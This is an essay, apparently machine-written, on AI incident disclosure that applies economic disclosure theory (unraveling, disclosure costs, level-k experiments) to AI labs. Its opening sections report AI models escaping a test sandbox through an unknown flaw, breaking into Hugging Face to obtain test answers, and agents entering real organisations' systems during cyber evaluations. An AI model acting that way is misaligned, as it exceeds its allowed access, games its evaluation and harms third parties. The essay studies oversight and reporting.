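# When One AI Lab's Incident Disclosure Pressures Others to Disclose

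## AI incidents and who learns of them

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers. Nine days later, its rival Anthropic reported three break-ins by its own models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

An AI lab is a company that trains advanced AI models. An incident disclosure is a lab's report to outsiders that one of its systems caused harm or could have. Labs have mostly been free to decide whether to make such reports. The question is whether one lab's disclosure puts pressure on the others to disclose too, and what limits that pressure. Long before there were AI labs, economists studied the same choice of whether to disclose, as faced by sellers who knew the faults in their goods and managers who knew what was wrong with the accounts.

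### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it, whether in a lab's own tests or in public use. Some incidents are misuse by customers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an AI-assisted scam that took $25.6 million. Others are product failures, and the paper also lists an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

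OpenAI disclosed that its models had acted outside the limits of a test. The test measured how well they could exploit software flaws, and the company had cut them off from the internet except for one program that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They guessed that the test answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets, and broke in to get them.

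Near misses are harder to define. Wei and Heim describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system, and continues to a situation, in which the flaw is exposed to the outside world. An event that follows is a near miss if it could have done harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. In Anthropic's tests, the hazard was a live internet connection on its contractor's test machines that neither company knew about. The situation arose when Anthropic set its model Claude to work on those machines with instructions to break into a fictional target. The harm events were six test runs, out of the 141,006 that the company later reviewed, in which Claude got into the systems of a real organisation. If Claude had noticed the open connection in one of those runs and left the real systems alone, that run would have been a near miss.

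Not every catalogue would include such a run. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether harm must have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes "near harm". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose definition many governments look to, counts only harm that has happened. Legislators have written their own definitions. People also disagree on how to count incidents. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents because four of them hit the same organisation, which is reasonable, but another lab could have counted six incidents, or one. A lab could therefore truthfully report no incidents even if its logs contained many near misses.

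### Who hears, and by what route

A lab can disclose an incident to the public, a regulator, other labs or the party harmed, and it can tell one without telling the rest. If the public learns of the incident, customers can leave. A regulator can open an investigation, and other labs can check their own systems for the same flaw. The party harmed can fix the vulnerability and change its passwords, or sue.

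It also matters whether victims are told before the public. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July, but by then it had reached only two of them, as The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also noted. The third could have read about its own break-in in the news, with its name left out.

Telling rivals about an incident is also different from telling the government. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, while incident reporting is a formal one-way notice to an authority after a particular event. Six member companies have been trying out confidential information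 sharing, so a lab can tell its competitors about a flaw without telling its customers.

A lab's audience is everyone whose beliefs about the lab matter to it: customers, investors, regulators, staff and rivals. Only part of this audience receives a disclosure. The audience also forms a view of a lab that has told it nothing.

A disclosure is voluntary when no law requires it and no outsider has forced it, prompted when an outsider has already found the incident or asked about it, and legally required when a statute demands it. A California law, for example, requires disclosure of the most serious incidents within 15 days. OpenAI's disclosure was prompted, because Hugging Face had caught the intruder and announced the attack the week before, without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI added that its own security team had spotted the activity internally, but it is unclear whether it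 would have gone public on that basis alone. Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary, since the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. But Anthropic began its search on 23 July because of what OpenAI had published two days earlier. A voluntary disclosure can therefore still result from pressure, and pressure from a rival's admission is the hardest kind to see from outside.

### What labs reported before July 2026

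Until that summer, labs wrote readily about other people's misuse of their models but much less about their own failures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's graded review of nine AI companies with evidence up to 3 June, lists nine reports by OpenAI on malicious use since February 2024, three by Anthropic and one by Google. These reports describe how the labs caught scammers, propagandists and state-backed hackers, and what they did to stop them. OpenAI also publicly explained why it had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much, but that fault was in a product people were already using.

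Labs also publish system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and risks. Labs issue them only when they release a model, which limits their use for reporting incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares them with a separate report, issued on a fixed schedule, that would cover everything a company runs internally but would require the company to take on a new routine. The difference matters for unreleased models. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and one of the three Claude models was also a prototype, so neither was on course to get its own system card.

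Hardly any lab had said what it would do after a serious failure. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. By June 2026 Anthropic had one, written to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind aimed to tell governments if a model reached a dangerous level of capability and the risk remained unmitigated, but this commitment did not cover incidents. The institute found no commitment by xAI or Mistral to notify governments, while the Chinese labs were subject to state rules on reporting unlawful content. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed eleven developers' frameworks and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. They warn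 that published policy is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a company, though outsiders had nothing else to go on.

The public record of incidents grew mostly without the labs' help. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database depends on submissions from the public, and Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' securities filings and found that the company responsible for the AI had itself reported 33 of them, or 1.7%. That figure covers companies that only use AI as well as the labs. It also leaves out incidents that nobody reported, and including them would make the share smaller.

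### What a lab gains and loses by disclosing

The first reason for a lab to disclose an incident is to describe it in its own terms before a journalist or a victim does. OpenAI headed its post as a partnership with Hugging Face to address a security incident, and closed it with a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Anthropic ended its own post by listing how its incidents differed from OpenAI's: it had found them itself, its models had used access that was already open while OpenAI's had broken through security, and its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. Disclosure can also earn trust, particularly when nobody else knew of the incident. A company that reports a failure it could have hidden gives people some reason to believe its other statements, and it would find it hard to prove such candour at less risk to itself.

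But disclosure can also lose a lab customers, prompt lawsuits and investigations, and help rivals. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing wave of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others over chatbots and suicide, and a lab's written admission would help a plaintiff. A lab may also help rivals incidentally. To explain the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to disclose that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, which probably interested competitors.

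A disclosure also invites questions. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes AI executives calling for a fuller account three days after OpenAI's post. The day before these calls, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged reporters' questions. The company promised a technical report without giving a date. A lab that had said nothing would have avoided all this, at least as long as nobody traced the attack to it.

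Whether a lab gains from disclosing an incident depends a good deal on who receives the report. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that a single system seldom serves both learning and punishment, because people will not volunteer a mistake to an office that may fine them for it. The Frontier Model Forum says much the same about exchanges between labs, whose value "erodes quickly" if members fear penalties, lawsuits or loss of competitive advantage. The Forum represents companies that would rather not be fined, but Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion without that stake.

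### Private information, verifiable information and equilibrium

Economists call information private when only one party to a transaction has it. Incidents in a lab's internal tests are among the most private kinds. The earliest of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April, and for three months the evidence tying them to Claude was in stored transcripts. Anthropic itself did not know until someone searched those transcripts in July, and a lab has to look for incidents before it can decide whether to disclose them. Such information can still leak. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI agents, objects that outsiders see only what developers choose to publish, but it also cites data from Transluce, a research group outside the labs, that moved the earliest known agent activity back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025.

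Information is verifiable when others can check it, so its owner can withhold it but cannot fake it. A car's service record is verifiable in this sense, unlike the seller's assurance that the car "runs beautifully". Much about a disclosed incident can also be checked. Hugging Face had its own forensic record of the attack to compare with OpenAI's account, and both labs turned to METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to examine how their models had behaved. A claim that there were no other incidents is far harder to check. When OpenAI stated on 28 July that it had so far identified nothing else as severe, an outsider had no victim's log to compare with the statement and would have needed access to every run the company had ever made. A lab can therefore prove that it had an incident much more easily than it can prove that it had none. For a used car it is often the other way round,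 since the seller can produce a good service record.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, as is everyone driving on the right. Being an equilibrium explains why a pattern lasts, but doesn't make the pattern good. With disclosure, the equilibrium also includes the audience's expectations. A lab's gain from disclosing depends on what customers would have assumed if it had stayed quiet, and that assumption depends on what labs generally do.

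### The early argument: nobody wants to go first

Before there were many AI incidents, people who thought about them expected developers to keep them quiet. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) wrote that fear of reputational harm gives each developer a reason not to share its incidents, "especially if they cannot trust competitors to share similar incidents", and called this a classic collective action problem. A lab that shares an incident bears the embarrassment alone, but everyone who reads the report can learn from it. The article condensed a 59-author report from 2020, and two of its authors worked at OpenAI.

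Whether one lab's disclosure gives another a reason to disclose can depend on how each fares when both do, as some invented numbers show. Suppose two labs each have an incident. If both stay silent, each scores 0. If only one discloses, it loses 5, and its silent rival gains 2 by learning from the incident and winning a few of the other's customers. Suppose first that each scores 1 if both disclose. Both would prefer this to mutual silence, but a lab whose rival has disclosed still does better by staying silent, scoring 2 instead of 1. Mutual silence is then the only equilibrium, and a first disclosure doesn't lead the other lab to disclose. Now suppose each scores 3 if both disclose, perhaps because the public learns that such failures are common and stops blaming any one company. A lab whose rival has disclosed then does better by disclosing too, scoring 3 instead of 2. Mutual silence is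 still an equilibrium, because a lab that discloses alone still loses 5, but mutual disclosure is now an equilibrium too, so if one lab discloses first, for whatever reason, the other may follow.

Avin and colleagues did not choose between these versions, and their remedies would help in either. They suggested that regulators might eventually require incident sharing, and that until then developers could report anonymously to a trusted third party, which would remove the names before passing the lessons on. Both versions assume that a lab that stays silent keeps its reputation, and neither considers what the audience might conclude from the silence. The assumption is plausible while nobody outside suspects an incident, but much less so once customers know that a similar lab has just found break-ins in its own logs.

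## Why silence should be read as bad news

Suppose customers, investors and regulators notice when a lab keeps quiet and ask why. Between 1978 and 1981, the economists W. Kip Viscusi, Stephen Ross, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out what would follow, though they were writing about sellers and company managers. They concluded that if everyone reasons carefully, almost every firm will disclose what it knows, including bad news, even if no law requires it. Economists call this unraveling, which *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarizes as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation". It is still the benchmark in the field.

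### Five labs

Suppose an audience would value five labs at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if all the facts came out. The audience knows these five figures but not which lab has which. Each lab knows its own figure and can either prove it, without expense or effort, or keep quiet, but it cannot pass itself off as another lab.

If all five keep quiet, the audience cannot tell them apart and values each at the average, 60. That undervalues the labs worth 100 and 80, so both disclose. The audience can now work out that the silent labs are the ones worth 60, 40 and 20, so it values each of them at 40. This gives the lab worth 60 a reason to disclose, which it didn't have before. Once it discloses, the audience values the remaining two at 30 each, so the lab worth 40 discloses too. The audience then correctly values the last lab at 20, whether it discloses or not.

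If the labs can follow this reasoning in advance, four of them would disclose on the first day. The lab worth 40 would publish worse-than-average news, even though it would have much preferred that every lab kept quiet, because silence would get it mistaken for the lab worth 20.

In the two-lab games, a lab that disclosed alone lost 5, so neither wanted to go first. Here the lab with the best news gains 40 by going first. The five labs are worth 300 in total whether they disclose or not, and disclosure only moves 60 from the two worst to the two best. An agreement to keep quiet would therefore be hard to maintain, since the best labs would be worse off under it.

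Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, put the result in one line. Let S be what a firm is worth given what its manager knows. The manager discloses if S is at least as high as the value of silence. There is therefore a disclosure threshold, x*, with the disclosing firms above it and the silent ones below. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so x* must equal the value of silence. But the value of silence is the average worth of the firms that stay silent, which are those at or below x*. Putting the two together gives

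x* = E[S | S ≤ x*]

where E stands for the average and the upright bar means "given that".

The only solution is the lowest value that S can take, because the average of a group equals its highest member only if all the members are the same. With five labs and a threshold of 60, the silent group is 60, 40 and 20, which averages 40, so the lab at the threshold would rather disclose. A threshold of 40 fails in the same way. At 20, the group has one member and its average is 20. The result doesn't depend on the number of labs. If values ran evenly from 0 to 100, the firms below x* would average half of x*, which equals x* only at zero. The audience can reach this conclusion without any ill will towards silent firms, because it correctly infers which firms stay silent.

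### What the argument takes for granted

Reading silence as bad news requires the audience to know that the lab has the information. In the example, everyone knew that each lab knew its own figure. If some labs might be silent because they have nothing to report, silence is weaker evidence of bad news, and a lab with bad news can hide among them.

Disclosure also has to be free or cheap. If it cost each lab 5, the lab worth 40 would be left with 35 if it disclosed and 20 if it kept quiet, so the outcome would be the same. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states more generally that a cost stops unraveling only if it exceeds what some firms would gain by disclosing.

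The information has to be verifiable. If any lab could announce that it was worth 100, all five would, and the audience would learn nothing.

The audience must also draw the right inference from silence. If customers kept valuing every silent lab at 60, whatever the others had disclosed, the labs worth 60, 40 and 20 would never have a reason to disclose. And the labs must foresee what the audience will infer. A lab worth 40 will stay silent if it expects customers to assume it is average, which is a mistake if they assume the worst instead.

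The example also assumes that the audience can adjust its valuation by any amount, but real audiences often have only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses consumers who choose between a few products and policymakers who choose between a few policies, and notes that full unraveling can then fail. Suppose all that matters to the five labs is whether a large customer renews its contract, and the customer renews with any lab it values at 50 or more. If all five keep quiet, the customer values each at 60 and renews with all of them. The lab worth 100 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so unraveling never begins. Much of the business with AI labs is probably like this, since a company either uses a lab's model or doesn't.

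### A clean record is hard to show

Unraveling depends on the lab with the best incident record disclosing early, but that lab has had no incidents, so it has the least to disclose.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states that Grossman and Milgrom obtained full disclosure by assuming that a firm can prove any true claim. Later models do not produce full disclosure when outsiders don't know how much evidence a firm holds and the firm cannot prove that it holds none. A lab with no incidents is in much the same position. It can support a claim to have had none only by publishing a completed search that states which runs it examined, over what period, and by what method, preferably with an outsider's confirmation.

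Suppose that, in the five-lab example, the lab worth 100 has had no incidents but cannot prove it, and the other four have had incidents that are more serious the less the lab is worth. The audience again starts by valuing a silent lab at 60, so the lab worth 80 discloses its minor incident. The silent labs are now worth 100, 60, 40 and 20, which averages 55, so the lab worth 60 discloses as well. That leaves 100, 40 and 20, with an average of about 53. The lab worth 40 does better by staying silent, and the process stops. The audience now overvalues the two worst labs, and the clean lab loses almost half its value because it cannot prove its record.

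Even this version generously assumes that the labs worth 80 and 60 can each prove that the incident they disclosed was their only one. Anthropic provided some support for such a claim by stating how many runs it had reviewed as well as how many had gone wrong.

Earnings are much easier to disclose than a clean incident record. Every company has a figure for the year, and the most profitable one is glad to publish it. Quality scores can be easier still. Britain's Food Standards Agency rates restaurant hygiene from 0 to 5, and owners in England may choose whether to display the rating. An inspector has already done the checking, so a restaurant with a 5 only has to put the card in the window. A lab that believes its record is clean has to search for incidents itself or pay someone else to, and the search may turn some up.

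Gaps in reporting are also harder to see. Readers can see when a company leaves its earnings out of a published list, but a lab that reports no incident in March looks the same as it did in February. If customers have never thought about incidents, they value a silent lab as though it had none. They then start by valuing it near 100 instead of 60, so even the lab worth 80 would lose by disclosing.

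### Streetcar companies in the 1890s

It is hard to test whether firms and their audiences reason this way, because laws now require most of the disclosures that investors care about. *Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) studies a period before those laws. In the 1890s American streetcar companies were replacing horses with electric power and needed a lot of capital. Roughly a quarter of it came from scattered investors in the eastern states and Europe. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the leading financial newspaper, began a quarterly supplement that aimed to list every company in the industry, including those that would not give their earnings.

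The setting suits the theory unusually well. Investors could be sure that a company knew its own earnings. The *Chronicle* paid for the printing and had a reputation for accuracy. Local competitors could already judge a company's business by watching how full its cars were, so they learned little from publication. Earnings as a share of invested capital, which the researchers used to rank the companies, explained 58% of the variation in share prices. The remaining uncertainty was whether companies would foresee how investors would treat silence.

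At first, many companies didn't disclose their earnings. The researchers followed companies in the Northeast through nine supplements, one from a trade journal in June 1894 and eight from the *Chronicle* up to November 1896. About 75% disclosed in the first supplement, and the share rose quickly over the following year and peaked at 95%. The average return of the companies still silent fell from one supplement to the next, which also fits the theory. The better companies were disclosing first, much as the lab worth 60 discloses before the lab worth 40.

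To explain the slow start, Bourveau and colleagues used a model called level-k thinking, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. A level 0 company ignores what others will do and in effect discloses at random. A level 1 company assumes everyone else is at level 0, so it expects silence to be valued at the average and discloses only if it is better than average. Its threshold in the five-lab example would be 60. A level 2 company assumes others are at level 1, so it expects silence to be valued lower and discloses at a lower threshold. A company that reasons all the way through discloses unless it is the worst. Using the model, the researchers estimated that for the first supplement 49% of companies were at the highest level, 27% were at level 2, and 24% behaved as if at random.

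Companies then seem to have learned. The model put more than 70% of those that stayed silent in the first supplement at level 0 in that round, and fewer than 30% in the next. They also tended to abandon reasoning that had served them badly in the previous round. The newspaper's editors had predicted this in 1894, when they called the silent companies short-sighted and expected most of them to learn the value of investors' confidence.

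The general benefit of disclosing, apart from a company's own results, appears to have declined over the period, which is evidence against other explanations such as a falling cost of disclosure or a growing need for capital. The evidence for learning is less firm. Even companies stuck at level 1 would all disclose eventually, because the better half of the silent group would start disclosing each quarter, so learning is needed only to explain the speed. A model in which the mix of reasoning levels changed over time fitted only slightly better than one in which it stayed fixed. The researchers also say that fully rational companies that began with different beliefs could have produced a similar pattern.

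The 95% also needs some care, because the researchers counted a company as disclosing from its first report onwards, although 24 of the 169 that ever reported were no longer doing so in the last supplement. That method is fair for earnings, which barely changed in relative terms over the period, so one report told investors most of what they wanted to know. It would be a poor way to count incident reports, because a search that finds no incidents in spring is no evidence about a test that a lab runs in summer.

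So unraveling can happen without a legal mandate. In this case it took more than a year, the companies had very little to lose by disclosing, and a newspaper asked them all the same question every quarter. Bourveau and colleagues would not expect near-complete disclosure where disclosing hurts the company or where investors are unsure what the company knows.

### Do people distrust silence enough?

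Records from the 1890s reveal little about how individual investors interpreted a blank entry, but laboratory experiments can directly test how people interpret silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second player, the receiver, then guessed the number, earning 110 points for a correct guess and less the further off it was. The sender's points depended only on the guess, rising from -29 for a guess of 1 to 110 for a guess of 5. In theory, senders reveal every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the sender stays silent.

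In practice, senders revealed high numbers and hid low ones. They predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers, at least when nobody told them afterwards what those numbers were.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, repeated the experiment with about 300 participants in Nottingham, pairing each sender with two receivers. In the basic version, senders revealed 90% of their 5s, 63% of their 3s and 27% of their 2s. The hidden numbers averaged 1.96, and receivers guessed 2.26 on average. Receivers did treat silence as bad news, since a player who inferred nothing from it would guess 3. But their guesses were still too high, and a sender with a 2 could usually expect a higher guess by hiding it. Letting receivers discuss their guesses for a minute beforehand made no significant difference, nor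 did a version that recast the numbers as restaurant hygiene ratings.

Senders made mistakes too. They hid more than a third of the 3s, although revealing a 3 would have produced a guess of 3 instead of 2.26. In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, senders withheld more than the theory predicts even though the receiver was a computer and could not be naive. Unraveling was also incomplete when Sheth had senders compete with each other in *Disclosure of information under competition*.

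A lab usually has more than one thing it could disclose. Farina and Leccese (2025) tested a similar situation in *Hiding a Flaw?* by giving some senders two secret numbers instead of one and letting them reveal both, either or neither. Someone who reveals a 4 and hides the other number seems to invite suspicion about the hidden one. Senders with two numbers revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% among senders with one, and when asked, they said they expected receivers to be more suspicious. But receivers were no more suspicious, and in both versions their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, as if they inferred nothing from silence. The extra disclosure came entirely from senders' mistaken fear of more suspicion. A lab might disclose for the same reason, though it could learn over time that its audience is more trusting than it feared.

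Senders can exploit a trusting audience by being vague as well as by staying silent. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, let senders be vague and found that they profited from it when receivers were less sophisticated. When the rules required precise statements, the messages became easier to interpret, but fewer senders disclosed at all.

Most of these players were students playing for a few pounds or dollars, and a pension fund or regulator deciding about a lab would probably think harder. The finding about feedback may be more useful. Farina and Leccese point out that in the original experiment, disclosure rose when players learned the hidden number after each round, and became nearly complete when they also took turns in both roles. The streetcar companies had feedback every quarter. A customer who wrongly trusts a silent lab gets no feedback unless the incident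 comes out some other way, as it did when Hugging Face caught an intruder in its own systems.

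## Why a lab can still stay silent

In these experiments, the receiver knew that the sender had a number, and the sender could reveal it without penalty. An AI lab's customers usually don't know whether it has had an incident, and a lab that reports one may face legal action over it. In the 1980s, economists and accounting researchers worked out how each of these differences can prevent unraveling, even when everyone reasons perfectly.

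### Labs with nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings, such as a forecast of the year's profit. One reason is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied the same problem and concluded that only some managers who have information disclose it.

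Smith's Stanford slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explain why some companies stay silent. A silent company's manager may know nothing, in which case the company is worth the average, or may be hiding bad news. Investors therefore value a silent company somewhere between the two. The worst companies stay silent because that value is more than they are worth. But it is always below the average, so a manager with above-average news still discloses.

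AI incidents are a harder case because the labs with nothing to report are better than average. Acharya and colleagues' threshold condition allows for this, and it can be applied to incidents using invented numbers.

Suppose a lab that has had no incident is worth 1. A lab that has had one is worth anything from 0 to 1, depending on how serious the incident was, and every value is equally likely. A share p of labs has had an incident. These labs can prove it at no cost, but the others cannot prove they have had none. Let t be the disclosure threshold.

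The silent labs then include all those without an incident, a share of 1 − p, each worth 1. They also include the labs that an incident has left worth less than t. These make up a share pt of all labs, and on average they are worth t/2. The value of silence is the average over both groups:

value of silence = [(1 − p) + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

As in the unraveling condition, the value of silence must equal the threshold, t. Multiplying out gives

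(1 − p) + pt²/2 = (1 − p)t + pt²

or, with everything on one side,

pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

This is a quadratic equation in t. The expression under the square root is (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p), which simplifies to 1 − p², and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p²) − (1 − p)) / p

If about a third of labs have had an incident (say p = 0.34), then t is 0.82, and labs disclose only the mildest 18% of incidents.

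We can check this with 100 labs, again valued on a scale of 0 to 100. The 66 labs without an incident are worth 100 each. Of the 34 with one, about 28 are worth less than 82, and these average 41. The 94 silent labs are therefore worth 7,748 in total (6,600 plus 1,148), or about 82 each. The other six labs are worth between 82 and 100, so they do better by disclosing. A lab worth 40 would lose more than half its apparent value if it disclosed.

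The audience knows that 28 of the 94 silent labs are hiding incidents, but not which ones. Acharya and colleagues prove that the equilibrium value of silence is the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could produce. If every lab worth more than 50 disclosed its incident, for instance, the silent labs would be worth 85 on average. The concealment hurts the labs without incidents, because the audience undervalues each of them by nearly 18.

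Disclosure is much more common in Dye's standard model with the same proportions. If the 66 labs with nothing to report were worth an average of 50, like the uninformed companies in that model, the threshold would be 45, and 55% of labs with incidents would disclose. Fewer labs disclose here because a lab that hides an incident gets mistaken for one of the best labs instead of an average one.

The formula gives full unraveling only when p is 1, meaning the audience is certain that every lab has had an incident. Even at p = 0.9, a lab worth less than 37 would stay silent. But the threshold falls as p rises, which is one way a rival's disclosure could matter. The exact figures depend on the assumption that all degrees of severity are equally common, which is unlikely for real incidents.

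### What disclosure costs

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia a year later took the other route. In their models the audience knows that the firm has information, but the firm has to pay to disclose it. If the cost is c, the firm discloses only if its worth minus c is at least the value of silence. Smith derives the threshold T from this:

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

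where x is the firm's worth. Without the c, this is the unraveling condition, which only the worst firm satisfies. If worth runs evenly from 0 to 100, the firms below T average T/2, so T is 2c. A cost of 5 then keeps every firm worth less than 10 silent. A cost of 50 or more stops disclosure altogether, because the audience values a firm at 50 if nobody discloses, and even a firm worth 100 gains no more than 50 by coming forward. In the five-lab example a cost of 5 changed nothing, but only because the labs were 20 apart.

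The two obstacles reinforce each other. In the incident example, a cost of 5 raises the threshold from 82 to about 88, and labs disclose roughly 12% of incidents instead of 18%. A cost of 17 is enough to end disclosure, compared with 50 when the audience knows that every firm has something to report. If all 100 labs are silent, the audience values each at 83, so a lab with a trivial incident can gain at most 17 by reporting it. Labs could therefore stay silent about even trivial incidents to avoid modest legal bills.

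Verrecchia meant the cost c to cover the harm that other people can do with the disclosed information. It does not include the effect of the news itself. If customers leave because a report convinces them that a model is unsafe, the lab's lower value already reflects that loss. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) quotes Verrecchia's example of Chrysler, whose chairman announced that the company's fortunes had improved. The car workers' union responded by offering fewer concessions.

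The biggest risk of disclosure for an AI lab may be legal. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes how companies that suffer a cyberattack sometimes turn to lawyers instead of safety engineers and bury the forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. A detailed incident report states what went wrong, when the lab knew, and what it could have done, which makes it useful to plaintiffs as well as to other labs.

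Regulators can add to the harm to a lab. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, making "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that the filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Anthropic also mentioned incidents involving other companies' models, so a lab may face some of the regulatory consequences whether or not it has disclosed anything. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists higher security spending and slower product launches as other possible consequences of a failure.

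Attackers can also learn from a report. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that too much detail about risks would help people misuse AI systems. They favoured sharing general lessons widely and giving the detail only to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted some legal protection for those who disclose. Limiting the detail to a trusted body would make disclosure less harmful to the lab, but customers and investors would learn less from the report.

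The cost of disclosure can change over time. Christina Zhu notes in her slides on Verrecchia's paper that if it falls, the threshold falls too, which could explain why companies report some bad news late. For example, a lab that fears revealing an unreleased model has less to lose once the model is on sale. The threshold also depends on how precise the information is. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes a later result of Verrecchia's that a firm loses more by withholding more precise information, which lowers its threshold. By that reasoning, labs should be more willing to report a clear break-in than an ambiguous log entry.

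A fixed cost is still a crude assumption. Smith notes the common criticism that the cost should depend on what the firm discloses. For incidents it almost certainly does, because a worse incident gives more people grounds to sue. Labs with the most serious incidents therefore have a further reason to stay silent.

Jovanovic found that firms disclose more than is good for society, and that the government should subsidize sales made without disclosure instead of requiring it. He warned that this result seemed to depend on special features of the model, such as the assumption that firms could not lie. In models of this kind, as in the five-lab example, disclosure only moves value from some firms to others, so firms as a group lose whatever they spend on it. But an incident report can also create value, because another lab may use it to fix the same flaw. Smith similarly allows that if disclosure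 hurts a firm because competitors learn from it, society may still gain.

### A cost that outsiders cannot see

For decades researchers treated these as two separate explanations. *Random Disclosure Costs*, an October 2026 paper by Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, combines them. Each firm has its own disclosure cost, which it knows and outsiders can only guess. If P is the value of silence, a firm worth x with a cost of c discloses when x − c is at least P. The equilibrium condition is

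P = E[x | x < P + c]

The value of silence is the average worth of the firms for which disclosing isn't worth the cost, c. If c is zero for every firm, the condition reduces to unraveling. If c is the same positive number for every firm, the condition gives Verrecchia's model. In Dye's model, c is either zero or infinite, because a manager who knows nothing cannot disclose. A lab that cannot prove it has had no incidents is in the same position.

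Silence then has more possible explanations. A lab may have had no incident, a serious incident, or a minor one that would be expensive to admit because, for example, the victim is likely to sue. Bertomeu and colleagues find that when disclosure costs are low on average, or already very uncertain, more uncertainty about them reduces disclosure. Under those conditions, labs may disclose less while nobody outside can tell what a court or regulator would do to them.

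The paper also corrects the common claim that a positive cost always leaves some firms silent. If everyone expects every firm to disclose, the audience will assume that a silent firm is worthless, so a firm worth 40 would pay a cost of 25 to be left with 15. Full disclosure can therefore be an equilibrium as long as no firm's cost exceeds its worth. But the same firms may have another equilibrium in which many stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that this second outcome is more likely, because firms that gain from silence could credibly ask the audience to interpret it less harshly.

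The other case does not depend on expectations in this way. If very bad news is common enough, the audience must allow for it whenever a firm is silent. In the paper's example, which uses a bell-shaped distribution with unusually long tails, the average firm below any threshold is worth at least 1 less than the firm at the threshold. A firm at the threshold would therefore pay any cost below 1 to separate itself from those below, and unraveling is complete. This result may not carry over to AI, even though the worst incidents could be catastrophic, because a firm's worth in the example can fall without limit, while a lab's shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares.

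*Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) also finds that full disclosure can survive a range of positive costs, in this case when investors process information imperfectly. It adds the stranger possibility that a higher cost can increase disclosure. When most firms already disclose, investors learn much more from a firm's silence than from the fact that it disclosed. For firms to keep disclosing at a higher cost, investors must think even worse of silent firms, which they do if only the very worst firms stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues found a similar equilibrium in their own model but rejected it as implausible.

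### Firms that volunteer bad news

In Dye's and Verrecchia's models, no firm volunteers news below the threshold. Real managers often disclose such news, which Smith treats as a problem for both models. He suggests that some managers want a reputation for being forthcoming, while others fear a lawsuit if they delay.

Differences in cost could explain this. Bertomeu and colleagues examined 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could have forecast their next year's earnings. Companies with better earnings relative to analysts' expectations were only slightly more likely to have issued a forecast. The fitted model implies a 38% chance of a forecast if earnings were one standard deviation above expectations, and a 30% chance if they were one below. If every company had the same cost and the same concern for its share price, the gap should be far wider.

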